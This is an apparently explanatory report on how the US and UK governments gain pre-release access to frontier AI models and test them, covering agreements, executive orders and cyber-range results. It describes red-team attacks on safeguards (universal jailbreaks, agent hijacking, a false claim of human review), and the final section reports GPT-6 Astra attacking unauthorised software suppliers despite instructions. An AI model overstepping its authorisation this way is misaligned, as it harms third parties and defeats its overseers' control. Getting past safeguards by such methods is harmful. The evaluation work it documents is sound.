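# How governments gain advance access to frontier AI capabilities and what they use it for

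## What is advance access, and where did it come from?

Advance access is a government's knowledge or use of an AI model's capabilities before the developer releases the model to the public. It can be a company's briefing to a few senior officials or a month of testing in a government laboratory. The practice concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute critical of the Trump administration, uses much the same definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It notes that the benchmark moves, so a model that officials want to see early one year may be ordinary the next. It considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders and counts all three as American, which is the main reason the US government features so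 prominently in this subject.

Much of the evidence comes from interested parties. Developers describe their own models and briefings, and journalists often rely on anonymous officials.

### One model from training to release

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview is the easiest example to follow. Anthropic published a system card for it (the technical report that developers usually issue with a new model) but did not make the model generally available.

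A developer first trains the model by running a vast amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called the model weights, until the network produces useful output. Anthropic saved snapshots of Mythos Preview during training, and its staff saw early signs that the model would be unusually strong. A government can get involved at this stage, mostly by learning that a company plans a training run, how large the run is and how the company will protect the resulting model.

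Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, its first such review, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In testing, its staff found that the model could autonomously discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. From about this point, a developer can tell a government something definite about what a model can do, and the government can test it.

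Testing by outsiders before a model's release is called pre-deployment evaluation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations. They looked at cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The next stage was release to selected partners. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Many partners had already had it for several weeks. A government can take part at this stage as another user, or by helping to choose the partners.

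Mythos Preview stopped there because Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra better illustrates the last stage, public release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber ability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) that OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations two days later, with ordinary paying customers to follow "in the coming days".

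These dates leave little time for advance access. Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, and less than four between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the start of its release. Public release is also less clear-cut than the definition implies. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, so anyone in that group still has access to capabilities that the public lacks.

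### Four depths of access

The shallowest form of access is a briefing, in which a developer tells officials what a model can do. Anthropic told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that it had briefed senior US officials on Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities before launching Project Glasswing. The briefings reached the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps to secure infrastructure such as banks and power plants, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. Officials learn from such a briefing that a capability exists, roughly how strong the developer thinks it is and perhaps when it will arrive. That is enough to start planning but not to check the developer's claims, and a developer may have commercial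 reasons to exaggerate a model's abilities or understate its dangers.

The developer's test results also show which tasks the testers set, how often the model completed them and where it failed. But the official sees only what the developer thought to measure. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that Mythos Preview scored so well on many of the company's most concrete tests that those tests could no longer measure the extent of its abilities, and the company relied more on its own judgement. Late in the process, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

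Officials who can query a model choose their own questions, but what they learn depends a good deal on its safeguards, the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. If a tester asks for a working attack on a web server and the model refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards and next to nothing about whether the model could build the attack. For some of its own risk tests, Anthropic therefore uses a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Governments get similar versions. In May 2026, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency that houses CAISI) stated in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tests with safeguards in place show officials what an ordinary customer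 will be able to get, while tests without them show what a criminal who defeats the safeguards or a state that steals the model could get.

Agencies within one government can have different levels of access. Two weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, some US agencies could use the model but CISA, the country's main civilian cyber-defence agency, could not, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA knew the model only from briefings, while a large bank already had access to it. Defense One (2026) reported that when CISA got access in June, it had no guidelines for using the model.

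Holding the weights is the deepest form of access. In his 2023 order on AI (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". Anyone with the full set of weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer watching, retrain it for a new purpose, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. A user who queries the model through the developer's service can do none of this, and the developer can cut that user off. Biden required companies to report who possessed the weights and how they protected them, but not to hand them over. The 2026 order, discussed below, provides for government "access" to certain models without specifying which kind.

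Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Every government, company and criminal gang then gets the deepest level of access at the same time, and a government that knew about the model early loses any lead it had in using it. Participants at the 2023 AI Safety Summit noted that nobody can withdraw an open-access model once it turns out to have dangerous capabilities, according to the UK government's summary of the discussion.

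### Why officials want early knowledge, and why developers hesitate

The clearest benefit is time to repair defences. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. That flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. A defender who learns of such flaws before attackers have a comparable tool can fix them first. It is less clear how much a few weeks would help. In a later post on widening the project, Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them, and the company has said that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years. A month's notice is probably most useful for protecting the few most important systems and for getting people and procedures ready, but it will not clear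 the backlog.

Early access also gives agencies time to try a model on their own tasks, so they can start using it sooner. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that President Trump, in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, told the national security agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that security staff across the government could use the strongest models.

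Advance access can also give a government knowledge that its rivals lack. Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, US intelligence agencies were discussing how such tools might help both friendly and adversary forces, Defense One reported in *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026). This advantage fades quickly, because once a developer announces a capability, foreign governments know it exists, and only the details and the use of the model remain exclusive. Keeping knowledge from rivals also conflicts with fixing software flaws. To get a flaw fixed, an official normally has to tell the software's maker, and the patch then reaches everyone, including rivals, so an agency that would rather exploit the flaw has a reason not to report it.

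Developers have their own reasons to give governments advance access. Anthropic confirmed in April that it had briefed the administration because of the risks Mythos Preview creates, as Cyber Daily reported in *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Developers that take part can also get technical feedback and, in the Congressional Research Service's view, closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies.

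The same analysts also list drawbacks. Officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of its red-teaming (tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave). Federal systems that collect such details become a target for spies and thieves. Delay is another drawback, since a company earns nothing from a model while it waits for a review and may lose its lead. The drafting of the 2026 order suggests how much delay mattered to the industry. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, an early draft provided for government access up to 90 days before release. The signed version cut that to 30. Trump had postponed the signing in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

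### From Bletchley to the order of June 2026

Formal arrangements for advance access date from one week in autumn 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and political and industry leaders met at Bletchley Park in England on 2 November for the second day of the AI Safety Summit.

The Bletchley meeting produced a shared intention to cooperate on testing AI models, but no legal duty to do so. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government recorded that ten countries and the European Union, together with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. The countries listed did not include China. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that models were tested externally before and after deployment. Britain also used the meeting to launch its AI Safety Institute,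 now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body without regulatory powers.

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and what their red-teaming had found on matters such as biological weapons and software exploits. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster with that capacity, running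 at its full theoretical speed, would reach the general threshold in about twelve days.

A threshold based on computing power suits a government that wants early notice, because officials can apply it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order that created the duty through Executive Order 14148, according to his notice to Congress, *House Document 119-28*.

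Voluntary access had begun before the repeal and survived it. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but he kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Tom's Hardware judged in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the core work stayed largely the same. When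 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but still had no permanent legal standing.

By then, Mythos Preview had turned advance access from a specialist arrangement into a political issue. Forecast International wrote in *Anthropic's "Mythos" Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) that Anthropic's announcement in April "sent waves of fear" through the cybersecurity and AI communities. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cyber-defence agency, decides which models qualify, using a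 classified test of their cyber abilities.

The government thus gained a way to access the models themselves, but without the legal right to advance information that Biden's order had created. The new arrangement is also narrower. A model with alarming biological abilities but ordinary cyber skills would have fallen under the 2023 duty if its training was large enough, but it would not qualify as a covered frontier model under the 2026 order.

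OpenAI followed much the same sequence before officials finished the framework. It showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August and have declined to publish it.

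## How do the voluntary testing agreements work?

CAISI has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither the Commerce Department nor the companies have published the agreements. Outsiders know about the terms only from press releases and company posts, which mostly describe the parties' plans and rarely state their obligations.

### The American agreements, clause by clause

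The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both are memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. According to NIST, the institute would get early access to major new models and work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The announcement did not define a major model or specify how many days before release access should begin.

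Both companies have since renegotiated their agreements. In May 2026, NIST said the partnerships now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, which Trump issued in July 2025. Under the plan, CAISI is to lead assessments of AI models that bear on national security, according to Tom's Hardware. NIST's 2024 announcement was mostly about safety and presented the work as building on Biden's executive order. Its 2026 announcement was mostly about national security, listed understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes, and did not mention the British institute. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' commitments changed as much as NIST's language did.

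The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover evaluation before release, assessment after release, and research. They also support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Because the improvements are voluntary, the developer decides whether to act on what the testers find.

NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, but it did not spell out a requirement, so presumably they sometimes leave the safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains how testers use such versions. Anthropic gave them a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, which let them develop an attack on an unprotected model first and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences.

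The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, probably because some test questions are secret. For example, an official who wants to know whether a model can correct a mistake in a weapon design cannot type the design into a company's ordinary service. NIST has not said how a model gets into a classified environment, including whether the developer installs a copy on government computers. If the developer does, officials would come close to holding the weights, and the agreements would give them much deeper access than the word "testing" suggests.

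The agreements vary in content. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* emphasizes methods as much as the company's own models. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared datasets, frameworks and workflows for red-teaming, which Microsoft compares to stress-testing a car's airbags and brakes.

CAISI reports completing more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. NIST said some covered state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May 2026. It did not say how many evaluations took place before release, how long they lasted, or how many led a developer to change anything. The count shows that the agreements are used regularly, but not how thorough a typical evaluation is.

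### Who does the testing

CAISI can bring in evaluators from other parts of the government. It does so through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
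- the Energy Department, together with ten national laboratories that it oversees
- Homeland Security, with CISA as its cyber specialist
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They develop new tests, assess national-security risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

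The taskforce exists mostly to provide expertise. Unlike a measurement agency, the Energy Department's laboratories employ many people who can judge whether a model's advice on handling plutonium is sound. But the taskforce also means that when a company signs with a civilian body, staff from the NSA or the Pentagon may examine its model. Those agencies have their own uses for a strong model, so a test of conventional military capabilities could interest them as possible users as well as risk assessors.

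Membership does not guarantee access to every model. CISA, a founding member, had reportedly only been briefed on Mythos Preview while other agencies were already using it.

### Meta's position

In late June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without a CAISI agreement, according to *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026). Both that article and *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its latest models. Meta's spokesperson told reporters that the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, Herald Business reported. A Commerce Department spokesperson called such talks standard practice for CAISI. Neither side appears to have announced a signing by early October.

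The gap matters partly because Meta has published the weights of many of its models. A developer can add a filter after release to a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. Evaluation before release is therefore more useful for an open-weight model than for most others.

### The British arrangements

UK AISI also relies on developers' consent. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says both companies gave it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that they do not make public. The institute says the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

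The British government has been more open than the American one about at least one of its agreements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses UK AISI, published its memorandum with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025) sets out a "shared intent" to collaborate on the government's AI plans and on preparing the country for transformative AI. The agreement runs for 36 months and covers public services and scientific research as well as security, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025). A note to DSIT's press release (2025) adds that the memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding and contains no financial commitments. For the security part, Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*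 (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced an expanded partnership with UK AISI on foundational safety and security research.

The drawback of this breadth is that the department that houses the testers also wants the company's help with public services and science. Good relations with the company probably help the testers get access, but they could also make it awkward for the department to publish a damaging result. CAISI is in a similar position, since the Commerce Department has made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI systems.

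Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI alongside its American one. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists research on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft did not include the second subject in its description of the American agreement.

The two institutes have worked together since April 2024, when the American commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed a memorandum on developing tests for the most advanced models, as described in Campus Technology's *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks* (2024). Later that year, the institutes jointly evaluated two models before deployment, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers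 the evaluation of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

In the joint evaluations, each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and interpretations. In the cyber part of the Claude evaluation, for instance, the American institute used 40 publicly available challenges, while the British institute used 47, including 32 it had kept private. Private challenges are useful because a model's training data may include published challenges and their solutions.

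### One evaluation from start to finish

The Claude evaluation is a good one to follow because the institutes published a technical report on it.

The public record does not show when Anthropic told the institutes that a new model was coming. The company signed its agreement with the American institute on 29 August 2024 and released the model on 22 October. If the American testers got the model under that agreement, they had at most 54 days with it before its release, and probably far fewer.

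Both institutes had access to a pre-release version for a "limited period" of unstated length (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They warn that an updated version might produce different results. This is a general difficulty with early testing, because a developer may keep changing a model after the testers receive their copy. Anthropic confirmed the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

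Staff first ran trial versions of their evaluations on a set of practice tasks and reviewed the results by hand, looking for anything that might make the model seem weaker than it was, such as a confusing prompt or a broken tool. They corrected the prompts and test environments before running the full set. Such corrections are part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. For many tasks the model acted as an agent, working through the task in steps. It received a description of the task and a list of software tools, then proposed an action. The testers' system carried out the action in an isolated environment and showed the model the result. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

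**Report to the developer.** The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Anthropic could therefore have delayed the model or altered it.

NIST's public summary of the evaluation, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, does not mention any change that Anthropic made in response. Both institutes had found ways around the safeguards they tested, but noted that other developers' systems had the same weakness.

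The report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's public release, so early users could not consult the government's results first. UK AISI withheld its findings on biology.

In May 2025 UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent (a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user) in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototype safeguards, a version of the model with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the separate models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

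The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack the prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testing would start again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its filters. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks (methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests), but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings.

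CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version in July. It found two flaws that looked harmless until the team combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Because CAISI found them after release, the case is a good argument for the agreements' clause on testing after release, which gets less attention than the one on early access.

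Testers from the two institutes got past an early version of Anthropic's filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that a patch was not enough, and the company restructured its safeguards.

### What each side gains

Governments learn what a model can do and how hard its safeguards are to defeat, and their staff get practice on systems that few outsiders see. Developers get specialists who test their systems for faults. Anthropic says governments bring deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Microsoft argues that companies cannot test for national-security risks alone, because CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with have expertise that nobody else has. OpenAI gives similar reasons, and adds that outside analysis builds trust in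 its systems and that the joint work increases adoption of AI.

These are the companies' own public accounts, and the companies have reason to make the partnerships sound productive. Describing specific faults makes the accounts more believable than most announcements, since a company gains little by inventing a fault in its own product, but each company chose which faults to describe.

Developers also have self-interested reasons to sign. According to Tom's Hardware, the May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. A company might well prefer a voluntary arrangement it had helped shape. Meta's experience suggests that staying out attracts pressure. OpenAI has also argued for a single national safety regime in which the federal government, through a stronger CAISI, leads the testing of the most advanced systems.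 It argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access. Developers that face different laws in different states also have a commercial interest in a single regime.

### What the agreements lack

The institutes cannot use these agreements to stop a release. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. They were cautious partly because they had tested a few subjects for a short time. The disclaimer also meant that Anthropic did not have to defy a verdict from the testers to release the model. If the 2026 agreements are no more binding than those of 2024 appear to be, a developer could hand over a model late or stop cooperating without breaking the law.

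Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept its side of an agreement if the text is not published. They may not know whether the testers had two days or two months, or whether they had the full model or a weaker one. The institutes do not always publish their own findings either. NIST and UK AISI both directed readers to the companies' posts about the faults found in 2025, which left the developers as the main source on how well their own testing went.

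Neither institute appears to have published rules on how long it keeps models, test results or company documents, or which other agencies can see them. The material is sensitive. For example, Anthropic gave testers the design of its safeguards and a record of known vulnerabilities, which together would be useful to anyone planning an attack on its products.

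## What do government evaluators test, and how much do the results show?

Most published results of government testing come from UK AISI, and most concern cyberattacks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Since then the institute has posted results for individual models, usually with the number of attempts and a long list of caveats. CAISI has given few details of its own evaluations.

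### From question sets to simulated networks

In the simplest test, evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions and software scores the answers, which makes the test easy to repeat on the next model. Leading systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A good score shows what a model knows, but it is weaker evidence that the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work or carry out a long task by itself.

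Cyber challenges require the model to act. In a capture-the-flag task, it has to break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. UK AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a gap within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's drop from 73% may come from a change in the tasks or settings, which is another reason not to read much into a few percentage points.

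The institute also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed real experts on more than a third of them. It uses these times to calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but it is hard to say by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

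Real attacks string many such tasks together, so UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with security flaws. The American security company SpecterOps helped design and build them, according to a testimonial from the institute in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The best known is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. Testers count the steps completed, so they can see how far the model got even when a run fails.

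All of these tests are better at proving that a model can do something than that it cannot. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a demonstrated ability a lower bound on what the system can do. The paper also warns that nobody knows how far success in one setting will carry over to another.

### Tests with people, safeguards and secrets

A human-uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. One group uses the model, another has only the internet, and the evaluators compare how often each succeeds. UK AISI found that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute tested this in a real laboratory.

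This comes closer to what officials want to know than a question set does. But the ratio alone does not show the absolute danger, because a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. Trials of this kind also need volunteers, supervision and laboratory time, so evaluators would struggle to fit one into the few weeks before a release. The published results are from 2025, so they describe older models than those officials now have to judge.

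Safeguard testing measures how much work it takes to get forbidden help from a protected model. One metric is how long UK AISI's staff take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which DSIT called a roughly 40-fold improvement, although every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Hours of skilled labour are a sensible unit only while attackers have to work by hand, and in February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

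Some tests need knowledge that only governments hold, such as the right answer to a question about nuclear weapon design. In 2024, UK AISI gave a similar reason for having state evaluators, saying they can build national-security information into their tests. CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but NIST did not describe a nuclear test when it announced the agreements. Because the NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check how many attempts the testers made, what help the model had, or whether the questions were any good.

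### How elicitation changes a score

A score depends on the model and on its instructions, tools and computing budget. Evaluators measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When UK AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per task, the model reliably solved five of the six longest challenges. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

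The institute knows that the limit understates what models can do, but keeps it to compare models over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a task length. The institute also uses a simple scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work), which lowers scores further. These choices are reasonable for measuring a trend, but an official planning defences needs to know the most that an attacker could get out of the model.

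On the ranges, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. On a harder range later in the year, a median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a criminal group could afford many runs and a state could afford thousands.

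Good elicitation takes time, and developers typically give outside evaluators limited time, access and technical information. GPT-6 Astra's median run on that harder range took 42.6 hours, so twelve runs in a row would take about three weeks. Testers can run them side by side, but they cannot fix a confusing prompt until they have seen how a model responds to it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the range took five months to design, build and secure. With 30 days or less before a release, evaluators can realistically use only tests they have already built, which reflect what they expected models to be able to do.

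### What ten attempts can show

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May UK AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

It is tempting to read these results as success rates of 30% and 60%, but ten attempts are too few for that. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a share *p* of successes in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

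(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the margin 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. The same calculation for the institute's other published range results gives this picture:

| Model | Simulated network | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
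| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The first two intervals overlap a great deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The two scores on The Last Ones therefore do not establish that the newer version was stronger. There is other evidence that it was, because it finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which the April version had never completed.

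For some purposes, how often a model succeeds hardly matters. One success proves that the task is possible, and an attacker who can easily retry needs only one. At a true success rate of 11%, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would still produce at least one success about 69% of the time. (Against a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder.) Frequency matters much more when officials want to rank two models or find out whether a developer's changes have reduced a risk, and ten runs are a poor basis for either.

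The last two rows have the opposite problem. UK AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that both Astra models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short one GPT-6 Astra run. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference between the models, so the doubts are about the simulated network.

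The institute deliberately built Zero Energy without a planted route to the goal and gave it stronger security than The Last Ones, but no staff were watching for intruders. The testers had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a faulty setting gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The agency also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

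UK AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for what the models can do on this range, since better tools or a bigger budget could only help them. But the danger to a real company could be lower, because it may have defenders who would notice the attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate test by the private evaluation company Irregular, suggests that models can get much better at attacks without getting much better at evasion. The average success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, while the evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%.

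The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Astra solved it in five hours in its fastest run, and the median was about 15. The institute's staff were wrong even though they have better access to unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies. Early access helps a government judge the model it has been testing, but perhaps helps much less in forecasting the next one.

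### What a model will do, as well as what it can do

In the range tests, evaluators told the model to attack, but UK AISI has also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that nobody had authorised. It ran this test in a simulation before the model's public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous cyber activity) switched off, and published the results in September 2026. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software suppliers and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but Astra's rate was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

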